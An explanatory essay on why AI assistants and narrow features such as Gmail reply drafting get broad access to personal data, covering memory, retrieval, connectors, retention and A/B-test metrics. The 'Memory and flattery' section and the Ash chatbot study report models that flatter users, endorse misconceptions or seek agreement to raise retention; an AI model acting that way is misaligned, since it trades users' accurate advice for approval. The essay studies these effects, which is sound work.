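# Why AI features are given broad access to personal data

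## What user context is and how a feature gets it

User context is information about a person that a system can give an AI model to use when answering. It can be a line the person has just typed, a hotel booking in an old email, or a log of the programs they had open yesterday. Companies such as OpenAI, Google, Apple and Meta build AI models into mail programs, phones, browsers and general assistants, and many of these products ask for a lot of user context. This is not very surprising in an assistant meant to run someone's errands, but it is more surprising in a narrow feature, meaning an AI feature with one stated task, such as drafting a reply to a message or suggesting a restaurant. A narrow feature can often read years of mail and files, even though its task seems to need little of that information.

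### A model keeps nothing between requests

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. Training sets the model's internal numbers, and answering a question does not change them, so nothing of the exchange remains in the model after the answer is finished. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for programmers using its models, describes each request as "independent and stateless". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells programmers to send the full conversation history with every request.

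Suppose a person tells a chatbot that they are vegetarian, and two messages later asks for a recipe. The recipe leaves out meat because the app sent the first message to the model again with the recipe request. If the app had dropped the first message, the model would not have received that information with the request. In *A view from DC*, a column for privacy professionals, Zweifel-Keegan distinguishes the model from the app around it, and the memory is part of the app.

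A model may have learned about a famous user from its training data. A company could also train a model further on one customer's messages. *It's (Getting) Personal*, a brief by Sampson and Bogen (2025) for the Center for Democracy & Technology, calls this conceivable, though companies mostly use such fine-tuning for whole groups of customers or fields of work. For nearly everyone else, any information a model has about its user comes from what software put in its input. Since a model can take in only so much text at once, the software also has to choose what to include.

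### The dinner invitation

Suppose a friend emails to ask whether the user can come to dinner on Friday at seven. The user presses a button, and a feature drafts the reply.

For this, the model needs only the friend's message and whether the calendar shows Friday evening as free or busy, which would fit in a few lines. It does not need to know what the user is doing that evening, because "Sorry, I can't make Friday" works for both a choir rehearsal and a meeting with a divorce lawyer. Only the user can say whether they want to go, by choosing "yes" or "no" or by correcting the draft.

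### Five routes into the input

A feature gets user context most simply from the prompt, which is what the user types or attaches. In an example from Sampson and Bogen, someone who asks about restaurants and mentions living in Wicker Park, a Chicago neighborhood, gets suggestions in or near it. Apps usually add earlier messages from the same conversation, in full or summarized, and any standing instructions from the user's settings. The user wrote all of this and has a fair idea of what the model received.

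That is less true of a memory feature, which carries information about a user from one conversation to later ones. The app keeps old chats, or notes made from them, and adds what looks relevant to a later prompt. Some apps save what the user asks them to save, and others select what to save automatically. Sampson and Bogen also describe user modeling, in which a separate model condenses a person's behavior into a profile. The profile can contain guesses about things the person never typed, such as their profession. It can be hard to find out which traits the profile includes.

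A third route is to search the user's files. In a common design, the system turns each stored passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the user's request in the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers, and adds them to the input. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Because the search compares meanings, a search for "dinner Friday" can find a note about a supper club even if the note contains neither word.

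A connector is a link that lets an AI system read or act in another company's service, such as a mailbox. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), Apple iCloud users have been able to connect their mail and calendar to ChatGPT since October 27, 2026, to look things up and change calendar events. Since late September, changes in some connected apps have also been able to trigger ChatGPT to act without a new prompt from the user.

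Screen capture needs no link to any particular service, because most of what a person does on a computer appears on the screen. Microsoft's Recall, announced in 2024, took a snapshot every few seconds so that users could find things they had seen before. Privacy International's *Your future AI Assistant still needs to earn your trust* (2025) recounts the backlash in detail. OpenAI's *Chronicle* documentation describes a similar tool, in which an AI session worked through selected screenshots and text extracted from them, and wrote notes for later use. Constantin's *OpenAI's new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes* (2026) reports that the tool's replacement, Computer History, records clicks, keystrokes and switches between apps on a Mac. Such tools gather ambient context, which is user context that software collects continuously in the background and not for a particular request. A single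 screenshot that the user sends with a question is not ambient, even if it shows the same screen.

Any of these routes could deliver the friend's invitation to the model. They differ in how much else comes within reach.

### Access, retrieval, retention and secondary use

A person who complains that a feature "uses my data" may mean any of four things.

- Access is what a feature may read, whether or not it reads it.
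- Retrieval is what the system fetches and shows to the model for one request.
- Retention is what the company or the device keeps after the model has answered.
- Secondary use is the use of data for a purpose other than the one the feature read it for, such as advertising or training.

A feature can be limited in one of these and broad in another. ChatGPT's memory has wide access but selective retrieval. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved notes, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources, but ChatGPT searches a user's history only when context seems likely to help. Retention can also outlast access. Disconnecting an app ends ChatGPT's access to it, but past conversations that already drew on the app's content remain.

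Computer History captures data very broadly but keeps the raw record only briefly. 9to5Mac reported that the Mac holds the logged events for up to 48 hours, and that OpenAI says its servers process them into notes without keeping the events afterwards or training on them. The notes stay on the computer as unencrypted plain text until the user deletes them. Chronicle also treated raw data and notes differently when it came to training. OpenAI did not train on the screenshots, but it could train on notes made from them once a later session had used those notes, if the user's settings allowed it.

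When a user pastes the dinner invitation into Gemini, Google's assistant, and asks for a reply, Gemini needs access only to that message. But under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and the guidance published with it, if a setting called Keep activity is on, Google saves the chat for 18 months by default and may use it to train models. If a human reviewer looks at the chat, Google keeps the reviewed copy for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original. With the setting off, Google keeps the chat for 72 hours and does not train on it, unless the user sends feedback, which includes the last 24 hours of chats. Google does not use Gemini chats to show ads.

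"Help me write", the drafting tool inside Gmail, can search the user's other emails and their files in Drive, Google's online storage. This gives it access to far more data than a pasted message contains, but Google states that it uses what the tool finds there only to improve the user's drafts. The pasted message may well be less protected from secondary use than the searched mailbox.

A company can also make access depend on retention. Gemini can read a user's Gmail or Drive through its connected apps only if Keep activity is on, so a user who wants Gemini to have that access must also accept longer retention.

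### What a reply feature can read

In Gmail, narrow AI features have gained access to more personal data while their tasks have stayed the same. In 2024, Gmail's AI-written replies drew on the email thread the user was answering. A year later, TechSpot reported that Google was extending them to draw on past emails and Drive files, with the user's permission, partly so that the replies would sound like the user. Google's *Improvements To Help Me Write in Gmail* (2026) announced a similar change in May 2026 to the drafting tool, which now looks for details such as flight times, children's soccer schedules and hotel booking codes without the user having to ask.

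Gmail's one-tap Suggested Replies do this too, for subscribers to an eligible paid plan. Users can open a list of the emails used for a suggestion, but Google notes that they cannot edit the list.

A feature handling the dinner invitation needs one message and one free-or-busy answer, but it may be able to read the rest of the mailbox and the user's documents. A general assistant given the same job may also have access to the full calendar, contacts, photos, location and past conversations.

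Some requests need several kinds of access at once, far more than the dinner reply does. Privacy International gives the example of a person who asks an assistant to book the nearest good tapas restaurant and invite everyone from the book club. The assistant needs the person's location, calendar and contact list, and a way to send messages.

### What the main assistants could read in late 2026

The descriptions below cover everything each assistant could read if a user turned on every source. Many of these sources are optional, and some are available only in certain countries or to paying subscribers.

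ChatGPT gained access to more personal data almost every week in the autumn of 2026. In September, OpenAI added a link to users' credit reports, explanations of connected health records, and a tool that takes meeting notes and deletes the audio once the notes are ready. It also added "dots", agents that keep working between conversations in the apps a user has connected. In October, it let free users in the United States link their financial accounts. The desktop app on newer Macs has also been able to read and search a person's text messages since August, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026) release notes. The Computer History feature is off by default, and users can choose which apps and websites it covers. OpenAI does not offer it in the European Economic Area or the United Kingdom.

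Gemini could draw on Gmail, Calendar, Drive and Photos, partly through an opt-in setting called Personal Intelligence. Google also lists call and message logs, contacts, installed apps and screen content as sources for Gemini on phones. In Chrome, Gemini reads the current tab and any others the user has shared, including parts of a page the user may not be able to see.

Apple and Meta handle personal data very differently, according to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (August 2026). Apple processes requests on the device when it can and sends harder ones to servers. It says these servers use the data only to answer the request and do not let Apple see it. This limits how much history Apple can build up for later personalization. Meta may use conversations with its assistant to personalize content and advertising across its services, although it excludes some sensitive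 topics, such as health and religion, from the advertising.

### The case for more context

Companies state parts of the following argument in public and leave other parts unsaid, so any full version of it is a reconstruction.

The first premise is that more context improves answers. A model that has seen how the user writes to a friend can draft a reply to that friend in the same style. Woodward (2026) makes the general claim for Google in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, writing that the best assistants "know you".

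The second premise is that the improvement shows in the metrics companies use to judge their teams. If the drafts get better, users accept more of them or come back more often, and the team that added the context can cite the increase.

Broad access takes less work to build than narrow access, because a team that asks once for the whole mailbox does not have to work out which messages each kind of request needs.

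Accumulated user context helps a company keep customers, because a rival assistant would start without that history. The history may also help the company sell subscriptions or advertising.

The harms of broad access fall on other people or come later. A friend who sends the user an invitation does not choose which systems will read it, and a leak may come years after the feature launches.

Conclusion: Each feature gets as much context as users and the law allow.

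This is a prediction about what companies will do, and someone could accept every step of it while deploring the result. If only premise 1 were true, companies would stop seeking more context once it stopped improving answers. Premises 3 and 4 set no such limit, since a company could want the photo library for either reason even if it didn't improve the dinner reply. The conclusion depends on premise 5, because a company that bore all the costs of holding personal data would presumably want more of it only up to some point.

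The rival principle, which privacy law calls data minimization, is that a feature should get only the personal data necessary for its stated purpose.

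## How much user context improves an answer

The premise that more context improves answers combines two claims that need different evidence. The total value of user context is the difference in quality between an answer that draws on all of it and an answer that draws on none. The marginal value of a record is the difference it makes when added to what the model already has. If Q(S) is the quality of the answer when the model sees a set of records S, the total value is Q(everything) − Q(nothing), and the marginal value of a record d is Q(S with d) − Q(S).

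Someone who asks for a recipe gets a much better answer if the model has access to the fact that they are vegetarian. An old message in which they turned down a steak then adds almost nothing. The total value of personal data can therefore be large while the marginal value of another record is near zero, or negative if the record is a distraction. When a company shows that its personalized answers are better than impersonal ones, it has measured total value, which doesn't establish how much a reply feature would gain from also reading the photo library.

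### All of the history, a twentieth of it, or none

*Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* (Hayashi and Shin, 2026) measured both on 180 multiple-choice questions from PersonaMem-v2, a collection of invented users with long invented conversations. Each question has a user's request and four possible responses, one of which fits a preference the user revealed somewhere in the history. In one example, the user asks how to deal with fine lines and uneven skin tone, and the right response recommends glycolic acid and sunscreen because the user had mentioned in passing that they prefer modern skincare to traditional remedies. The histories averaged about 157,000 characters, the length of a novella. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 chose among the responses, and guessing would get 25% right.

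The researchers kept the questions fixed and changed the context the model received. For the relevant 5%, they split the history into sentences, ranked them by similarity in meaning to the request, and took them from the top until they had nearly 8,000 characters. Another version was a summary of similar length, which GPT-5.6-terra wrote without being given the request. The evidence-alone version contained only the snippet in which the user revealed the preference. The benchmark's makers had marked these snippets, so this version shows what perfect selection would achieve, but no real product could copy it.

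| What the model saw | Share of history | GPT-5.6-terra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 0% | 20.0% | 21.7% |
| First half of the history | 49.6% | 36.1% | 48.3% |
| Most relevant 1% | 1.2% | 37.2% | 46.7% |
| Most relevant 5% | 4.7% | 40.6% | 54.4% |
| Summary | 5.5% | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| Full history | 100% | 43.3% | 54.4% |
| Evidence alone | 1.1% | 58.9% | 70.0% |

The total value here is large: the full history raised accuracy by 23 points for one model and 33 for the other. To compare the shorter versions, Hayashi and Shin computed the share of that improvement each one kept:

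gain recovered = (accuracy with the short version − accuracy with no history) ÷ (accuracy with the full history − accuracy with no history)

For GPT-5.6-terra, the most relevant 5% of the user's history recovered 88% of the gain from the full history, calculated as (40.6 − 20.0) ÷ (43.3 − 20.0). For Claude Opus 5.5, it recovered 100%. Even the most relevant 1% recovered about three quarters of the gain for both models. Adding the other 95% of the history to the most relevant 5% raised GPT-5.6-terra's score by less than three points and didn't raise Claude Opus 5.5's.

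Both models scored 15.6 points higher with the evidence alone than with the full history. The full history included the same snippet, along with almost ninety times as much text, so the irrelevant material lowered their scores.

History helped most on questions about preferences that run against a stereotype. Without any history, both models scored 3.3% on these questions, far below chance, presumably because they guessed the stereotypical preference. With the full history, they scored 46.7% and 56.7%. I think this is the study's best evidence for premise 1, since an assistant that knows nothing about a person will tend to treat them as a typical member of the group they appear to belong to.

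The shorter versions failed badly on one group of 30 questions, in which the user had stated a preference and later asked the assistant to forget it. The relevant 5% scored 16.7 points below the full history for both models, and the summary scored 33.3 points below. Hayashi and Shin suggest, but did not test, that a short version can keep the preference and drop the request to forget it. They conclude that a company has to apply deletion requests to the stored history itself, rather than only filter what the model sees.

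The study is small, and its users and conversations are synthetic. It tests choosing a response, not writing one, and it ran each condition only once. The 5% result shows at most a rough match with the full history, because the 95% interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 7.8 points worse than the full history to 7.8 points better. The benchmark also counts the personalized response as correct by definition, though real users might disagree.

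### Showing the model less and collecting less

The experiment supports showing the model less of a user's history, but it does not directly support collecting less. The search for the relevant 5% still ran over the whole history, and it picks a different 5% for each request.

The table's row for the first half of the history is a crude test of narrower access. A system that could read only that half lost 7.2 points with GPT-5.6-terra and 6.1 with Claude Opus 5.5, although it showed the model ten times as much text as the relevant 5%. Accuracy was much lower still with only the opening 5% of the history, which contained the needed evidence for at most 6.7% of the questions. An arbitrary cut in access therefore reduces accuracy, at least for an assistant that must handle any request. A narrow feature could instead limit access by kind of data, for example by reading the calendar but not the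 photos, but Hayashi and Shin did not test that.

A more selective system has the same limitation. *Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small program that adds a user's past records to the prompt one at a time and stops when it predicts that more won't help. It can stop before adding any, but by then the system has already searched the user's history.

### What the next record adds

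That program let Liu and colleagues measure marginal value directly. They used six tasks from a benchmark called LaMP, which include predicting a user's star ratings, writing headlines and rephrasing tweets as the user would. The usual design shows the model a fixed number of relevant past records. Among the numbers they tried, quality was highest at five records and slightly lower at ten. The records made the result worse than using none in 23.2% of cases at five records and 31.7% at ten.

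When the program was forced to keep going after it had decided to stop, one extra record helped about as often as it hurt (18.0% of cases versus 16.9%). Three extra records helped in 9.9% of cases and hurt in 35.9%. *PersonaFactor* (2026) similarly reports that performance in personalized question answering rises quickly over the first few items of history and then levels off, dipping slightly as irrelevant or competing preferences are added.

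I find another test by Liu and colleagues more troubling for premise 1. They replaced a user's records with closely matched records from other people and measured how much each set raised the log-likelihood of the correct output. The user's own records raised it by 0.041 per token (a word or part of one), and the other people's records raised it by 0.024. On this measure, well over half of the apparent benefit of personal history came from having a similar example of the task in the prompt, whoever it came from. A company that only compares answers with and without a user's history would credit the whole benefit to personal data.

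Google said it let Gmail's reply feature read past mail partly so that replies would sound more like the user. These results suggest that a handful of well-chosen messages might provide most of that benefit. But LaMP's tasks are short and standardized, and a sensitive email to a relative may need more messages.

### Taking details out of the prompt

Another way to find out what a model needs is to remove information until the answer gets worse. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) did this in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, using 315 open-ended prompts from real chatbot conversations and 218 exam-style questions in medicine and law.

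Software first marked the personal details in each prompt. Each detail could be replaced with a label, made vaguer ("a city in the U.S." for New York), or kept. The search started with the most heavily censored version of the prompt and restored a little information at a time until the model's answer was good enough. For the open-ended prompts, the software replaced any labels in the answer with the real details, and GPT-4o then judged the answer by comparing it with the model's answer to the original prompt.

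The table shows what happened to the personal details in the open-ended prompts, on average, at the point where the search stopped.

| Model that answered | Removed | Made vaguer | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6% | 9.9% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 79.6% | 10.0% | 10.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.5% | 10.6% | 11.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | 75.3% | 12.5% | 12.2% |
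| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 11.2% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.9% | 12.0% | 18.1% |
| EXAONE Deep 32B | 60.4% | 17.4% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% |

On the exam questions, GPT-5 did not need 97.1% of the details at all. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a patient's name has no bearing on a diagnosis, and the test included only questions that all nine models had answered correctly five times in a row.

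All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, but the broad pattern is still useful. The larger models mostly needed fewer personal details than the smallest one, so there is no sign that better models require more disclosure. The result also concerns details that users had typed themselves, which one would expect to be the most relevant context.

The experiment's result is narrow because the details removed were things like names, places, dates and employers. Removing a person's name is very different from removing the fact that they are vegetarian, so the result is little evidence about preferences. Putting the details back afterwards also shifts the need for them to other software. A model can draft a reply to a dinner invitation without the friend's name or the day of the dinner, but the software that checks the calendar needs the real day.

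Zhou and colleagues also asked the models to predict which details they could do without. The models were bad at this: they tended to make a detail vaguer when they could have removed it, and in most cases they would have kept more than the search had found necessary. This is a problem for any product that lets the model decide how much of a person's data to look at.

### When context makes answers worse

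A memory about a user can be accurate but irrelevant to an answer. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) gives the example of a person who likes Sichuan food. That preference doesn't matter when they check the weather, but it may be worth considering when they order dinner. If they are vegetarian, being vegetarian should always affect the order.

Models with memory often misuse what they remember about a user. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 1,700 questions based on the long conversation histories of 20 speakers. The questions check for irrelevant personal remarks, repeated use of the same memory, and sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy. Adding a memory system lowered a model's score by between 26.2% and 61.1%. On questions unrelated to the user's interests, GPT-4o mini scored 99.9 out of 100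 without memory, 77.6 with a simple search of past conversations, and 38.0 with MemU, a more elaborate system that summarizes the user.

The memory systems caused part of the problem by returning something even when nothing was relevant. The models then gave this material more than twice as much attention (the weight a model places on each part of its input), relative to its length, as the user's question. MEMOS, the best of the four systems at recalling facts in a separate test, was among the worst at leaving out irrelevant ones.

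By design, most OP-Bench questions reward a model for not using personal information, so a model with no memory is bound to do well. The benchmark measures a drawback of memory but not the benefit. A study comparing the two should ask people about answers to their own questions.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports an experiment in which 87 participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. The same model wrote both answers, but it saw nine items from a profile of the participant when writing one of them. Participants preferred the answer with memory 38.7% of the time and the answer without it 41.9% of the time, and otherwise had no preference. When the model was instructed to bring in personal context wherever it could, participants preferred the answer without memory by 49.3% to 34.6%. When it was instructed to use a memory only if that would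 meaningfully improve the answer, they slightly preferred the answer with memory, by 43.3% to 40.6%.

The model mattered more than the instructions. With the ordinary instructions, people preferred answers that used memory when Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.2 wrote them, but preferred answers without it when Gemini 3.1 Pro did, by 59.5% to 30.7%. So I don't think the overall figure shows that memory is useless. The researchers also chose pairs in which memory made a substantial difference, so we can learn little from the results about the many questions where it doesn't. People were not very consistent either. When ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, they preferred the same answer 68% of the time.

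Automatic graders chose answers with memory much more often than people did. When participants had a clear preference, they chose the answer with memory 45.0% of the time. A language model acting as judge chose it 67.2% of the time, and a scoring model of the kind used in training chose it 81.1% of the time. A company that relies on such graders would overestimate how much personal data improves its answers.

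### Memory and flattery

OpenAI had to withdraw an overly flattering version of ChatGPT in 2025, and user context also seems able to make models more flattering. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one, sending it an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models these histories and asked them for advice on ten everyday conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong.

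Without any context, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such answers 30% of the time. A memory profile distilled from a student's conversations raised that rate by 45 percentage points. The profiles raised it by 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 mini. The full conversations raised it much less, by 12 points for Gemini, 2 for Claude and 4 for GPT-4.1 mini. For Llama 4 Scout, the conversations raised the rate by 25 points, while the profiles made no significant difference. Neither made a significant difference for GPT-5.1, the newest of the five models.

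The profiles were shorter than the conversations they came from, so the amount of personal data cannot explain the result. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalize, which came with the profile, had more effect than the information in it. But length can also matter. Conversations unrelated to the user still made Llama 4 Scout 15 points more sycophantic and Gemini 2.5 Pro 9 points more.

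They also asked two of the models to explain political issues and policies with and without access to a student's history. Students found that the explanations leaned further towards their own views only where the model had correctly inferred those views. Here, unlike in the advice task, it was information about the person that made the answers worse.

The study used students, a simple home-made memory system and models that companies have since replaced. The result for GPT-5.1 also suggests that developers can fix at least some of the problem. But *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found a similar problem with questions of fact. When simulated users voiced a misconception in conversation, models with memory systems went along with it more often than models that had read the old chats. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories from a conversation, plausibly because a note such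 as "believes X" leaves out the discussion around it, including any correction. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests what an agent does with a memory after finding it, including whether it can ignore or update it.

### Older evidence from shopping and search

Companies had learned much about the value of personal data before they put language models into their products. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on Alibaba, the Chinese online marketplace, in which the home page stopped using personal data to recommend products to a random group of 555,800 customers. Clicks on the recommendations, product browsing and sales all fell sharply compared with customers who still got personalized recommendations. The page showed a narrower range of popular products, and small specialist sellers lost the most.

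This result is evidence that personal data benefits users. But the experiment compared personal data with none, so it measured the data's total value and doesn't show whether Alibaba could have kept most of those sales with a tenth of the data. The result may also not apply to a feature that drafts replies, because that feature starts with a message to answer, while a home page must be filled before the user has asked for anything, with very little to base the choices on if there is no personal data. Clicks and sales are also an imperfect measure of benefit to customers, though people presumably click more on things that interest them.

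*Search Engines and Data Retention* (Chiou and Tucker, 2017) came closer to measuring the marginal value of additional user data. Under pressure from European regulators, Yahoo cut the time before it anonymized search records from 13 months to 3 in December 2008, and Bing cut its period from 18 months to 6 in January 2010. If the older records had been improving results, people should have had to search again more often after the cuts. Chiou and Tucker therefore measured how often British users went straight from one of these search engines to another search page, and compared the change with that at rival search engines over the same weeks. They found no measurable loss of accuracy.

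The measure is crude, as Chiou and Tucker acknowledge, and a user can get somewhat worse results without searching again. The search engines also generally removed identifying information rather than deleting the queries themselves. Yahoo evidently saw some value in older records, because in 2011 it went back to keeping them for 18 months, saying it needed more data on user behavior for personalized services such as shopping recommendations. That is compatible with the finding, since old records may do little for someone who has typed exactly what they want but more for recommendations, which have to be inferred from past behavior.

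A smaller experiment shows that an extra source can add modest value. When Lei, Chen and Sen (2023) removed a Chinese technology company's access to data from a leading search engine, clicks on the company's own search suggestions fell by 4.6%. The data was external, not personal, but removing one source and leaving the rest in place is the kind of test required for premise 1.

### Nobody knows which detail will matter

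Most of these results do not undermine the best argument for broad access, which is that people cannot always tell in advance which information will be useful. For example, a good answer to a request for a morning routine may depend on a remark about night shifts that the user made weeks earlier, without mentioning mornings. A system that can read only what looked useful in advance will miss remarks like this.

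The skincare question illustrates this. The search used the request and found the user's remark about preferring modern products. GPT-5.6-terra wrote the summary without seeing the request, so it focused on the user's interest in art and left the remark out. Both models answered correctly with the search results and incorrectly with the summary. Even the search retrieved some of the needed evidence for only 61% of questions, so current tools don't select the right details reliably enough to discard the rest.

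*AskWearables* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested software that gives an assistant a short calculated answer to each question about fitness-tracker data, instead of the usual whole record. Across nine models and 100 questions about invented people, accuracy was 97% with the calculated answers and 83% with the whole record, which gave the model 12.5 times as much data. Some of the gain came from having code do the arithmetic, and the gain shrinks to 7 points without the runs that hit a length limit and one question that suited the software. On answerable questions from another group's test, which the designers had not planned around, the software scored 50%, against 56% for the whole record. After the designers revised the software, both methods scored 55% on a new set of questions when judged by what the questions literally asked, but the software still scored lower on the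 test's own answer key. Giving the model less data worked very well when the designers had anticipated the question, but anticipating questions took extra work.

This is an argument for letting a system search widely when a request comes in, but not for using the data for anything else. It also sets no limit on how many sources to include, since any source might one day contain the crucial detail. And it doesn't account for a drawback of adding sources, which is that each one gives a search more chances to return something irrelevant. The models in these tests were not good at ignoring irrelevant material they received.

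The argument is much stronger for a general assistant, which may face any request, than for a feature with one job, but it has some force even for the dinner invitation. Suppose the user had told a colleague by email that they would be abroad that Friday but had never put the trip in their calendar. A feature that reads only the invitation and the calendar would draft an acceptance, while one that also searches the mailbox might catch the conflict. However, the user is about to read the draft, and most people remember that they are going abroad. Whether mailbox access is worth having for the reply feature depends on how often such conflicts arise and how often the user would miss them. None of these experiments measured either for a reply feature.

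## What personalization metrics reward

A company deciding whether its reply feature should search the whole mailbox will probably give the broader version to some users and track a few numbers it already collects, rather than count how often the search reveals a trip the user had forgotten. According to Premise 2, these numbers go up when a feature gets more user context. Even if they do, the decision also depends on what they don't measure.

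A personalization metric is a number a company uses to judge whether tailoring a product to its users works. Most are ordinary product metrics, and each can rise for reasons that have little to do with helping anyone.

| Metric | What the company counts | How it can rise without helping |
|---|---|---|
| Daily users | People who use the product on a given day | The company makes the button more prominent |
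| Return rate | Share of users who come back within a set time, such as 30 days | Users come back to fix what went wrong |
| Sessions per user | Visits per person in a day or week | One job takes two visits |
| Thumbs-up rate | Share of rated answers that users approve | The answers flatter users |
| Acceptance rate | Share of suggestions that users keep or send | Users in a hurry send drafts they don't much like |

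Companies run A/B tests to find out whether a change to a product caused a rise in a metric. Software randomly assigns users to two groups and gives each group a different version of the product. Group A might get a reply feature that can read only the invitation and the calendar, while group B gets one that can also search the mailbox. The groups should otherwise be alike, so if their results differ by more than chance would explain, the company can attribute the difference to mailbox access.

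Comparing people who chose to connect their mailbox with people who didn't would not show whether connecting it makes them come back, because keen users are more likely to do both. Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) reports over 80% retention among people who engage with Shape Your Feed, a tool for adjusting what Facebook shows them, but people who bother to adjust their feed were probably going to stay anyway.

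### Useful, liked and used

Usefulness is how much a product helps people do what they came to do, satisfaction is how much they like it, and engagement is how much they use it. The first three metrics in the table measure engagement, and the thumbs-up rate measures satisfaction. The acceptance rate comes closest to measuring usefulness, though a user can accept a draft and later regret it.

The three often rise together, but they can diverge, as with a feature that drafts replies. A user can accept a perfect draft with one tap and leave, while a poor one may take three attempts. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. The company says it looks instead at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because that shows they find the product useful.

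Return rates can mislead too. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict how users of Ash, a mental health support chatbot, would react to a reply. They used it to choose among candidate replies in conversations with simulated users, and a second model then predicted whether each user would return.

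Choosing replies only to make the user agree achieved 95% of the predicted retention gain from a mix of 26 signals. But the simulated users wrote shorter messages and expressed fewer insights about themselves. Choosing replies for signs of therapeutic progress, such as an insight or a commitment to change, achieved less than 40% of that gain. A company that looked only at return rate would have picked the chatbot that sought agreement over the one that seemed to do more good. These results are predictions about simulated people, and Zhu and colleagues trust them to rank the options but not to measure how much the options differ.

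The mix of signals was then tested on real users in a three-week A/B test with about 6,700 people per group. It raised the share who returned after one day by 2.15 percentage points and after seven days by 2.60. Those users also voiced more insights. So engagement and usefulness can improve together, at least when a company measures both and checks for cases where one improves without the other.

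### An invented example

Suppose that 40.0% of people who use the narrow reply feature return within 30 days, and that access to the whole mailbox raises this to 40.6%. All the numbers in this example are invented. A common approximation gives the number of users the company needs in each group to detect the difference:

n = 16p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the return rate before the change and d is the difference to detect. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up, where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no real difference and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d. The test therefore needs 16 × 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 0.006², or about 107,000 users per group. In a group of that size, mailbox access brings back about 640 more people.

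Suppose that mailbox access also leads to a serious disclosure for 1 user in 100,000. For example, a draft declining a dinner invitation mentions the user's divorce lawyer, and the user sends it without reading it closely. The company should expect about one such case in the test group, with a 34% chance of none. A single case would be very weak evidence, even if someone reported it. Detecting a rise from zero to 1 in 100,000 would take about 800,000 users per group, by the same formula with p as the average of the two groups' rates.

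The return rate would not reveal the problem either. If everyone who suffered a disclosure left for good, the rate would fall by at most 0.001 percentage points, compared with a gain of 0.6 points. But the harm adds up once the feature launches. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in 2025, and 1 in 100,000 of them would be 5,000 people.

The mailbox example's rise from 40.0% to 40.6% is a relative gain of 1.5%, and companies act on much smaller gains. *SWIM* (2026) reports a 0.048% gain in a measure of seven-day retention on Kuaishou, a video app with more than 400 million daily users. *SERM* (2026) reports a 0.0359% gain in 14-day retention from a change to a search system, and treats it as significant.

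Companies need very large test groups to detect gains that small, which weakens the excuse that disclosures are too rare to find. Kuaishou's test covered 5% of its traffic, or roughly 20 million people if traffic is spread evenly. A harm that affects 1 user in 100,000 would occur about 200 times in that group. A company of that size could detect the harm if it recorded disclosures as carefully as it records visits.

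### Access that changes nothing on the screen

Unlike a disclosure, most unneeded access produces no event that someone could count. If a feature is allowed to read ten years of mail but retrieves none of it when drafting a dinner invitation, its draft will be the same as one from a version with narrower access, and the user will behave the same way. An A/B test compares behavior, so it shows no downside to the broader access.

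The extra data increases the harm if someone breaks into the account or the company later finds a secondary use for the mail. Either may happen long after a 30-day test has ended. The friend who sent the invitation also bears some of this risk, but is in neither group of the test. When the extra data improves a draft, the benefit comes immediately, to a user in the test, and in a form the company already measures.

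The choice of comparison can also favor broad access. Testing the mailbox version against the old one measures only the total value of the mailbox. To measure what the rest of the mail adds beyond recent messages from the same friend, the company would need a third group with a version that can read only those messages. A team has little reason to run this comparison unless someone asks for it, because the narrower version will probably tie at best.

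Product metrics capture one downside of broad access. A request to read all of someone's mail may put them off, and the company will notice if many people refuse or abandon the setup. This gives a team some reason to ask for less, but also a reason to word the request more reassuringly or to wait until the user already depends on the feature.

### Whether the numbers go up

Meta gives investors more detail about its metrics than most companies do. Its *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) reports that sessions per user of its assistant, Meta AI, rose by a double-digit percentage after Meta switched the assistant to a new model, Muse Spark. By July, 60% more people were using the assistant each day than before the switch. Neither figure isolates the effect of personal data, because the model had changed.

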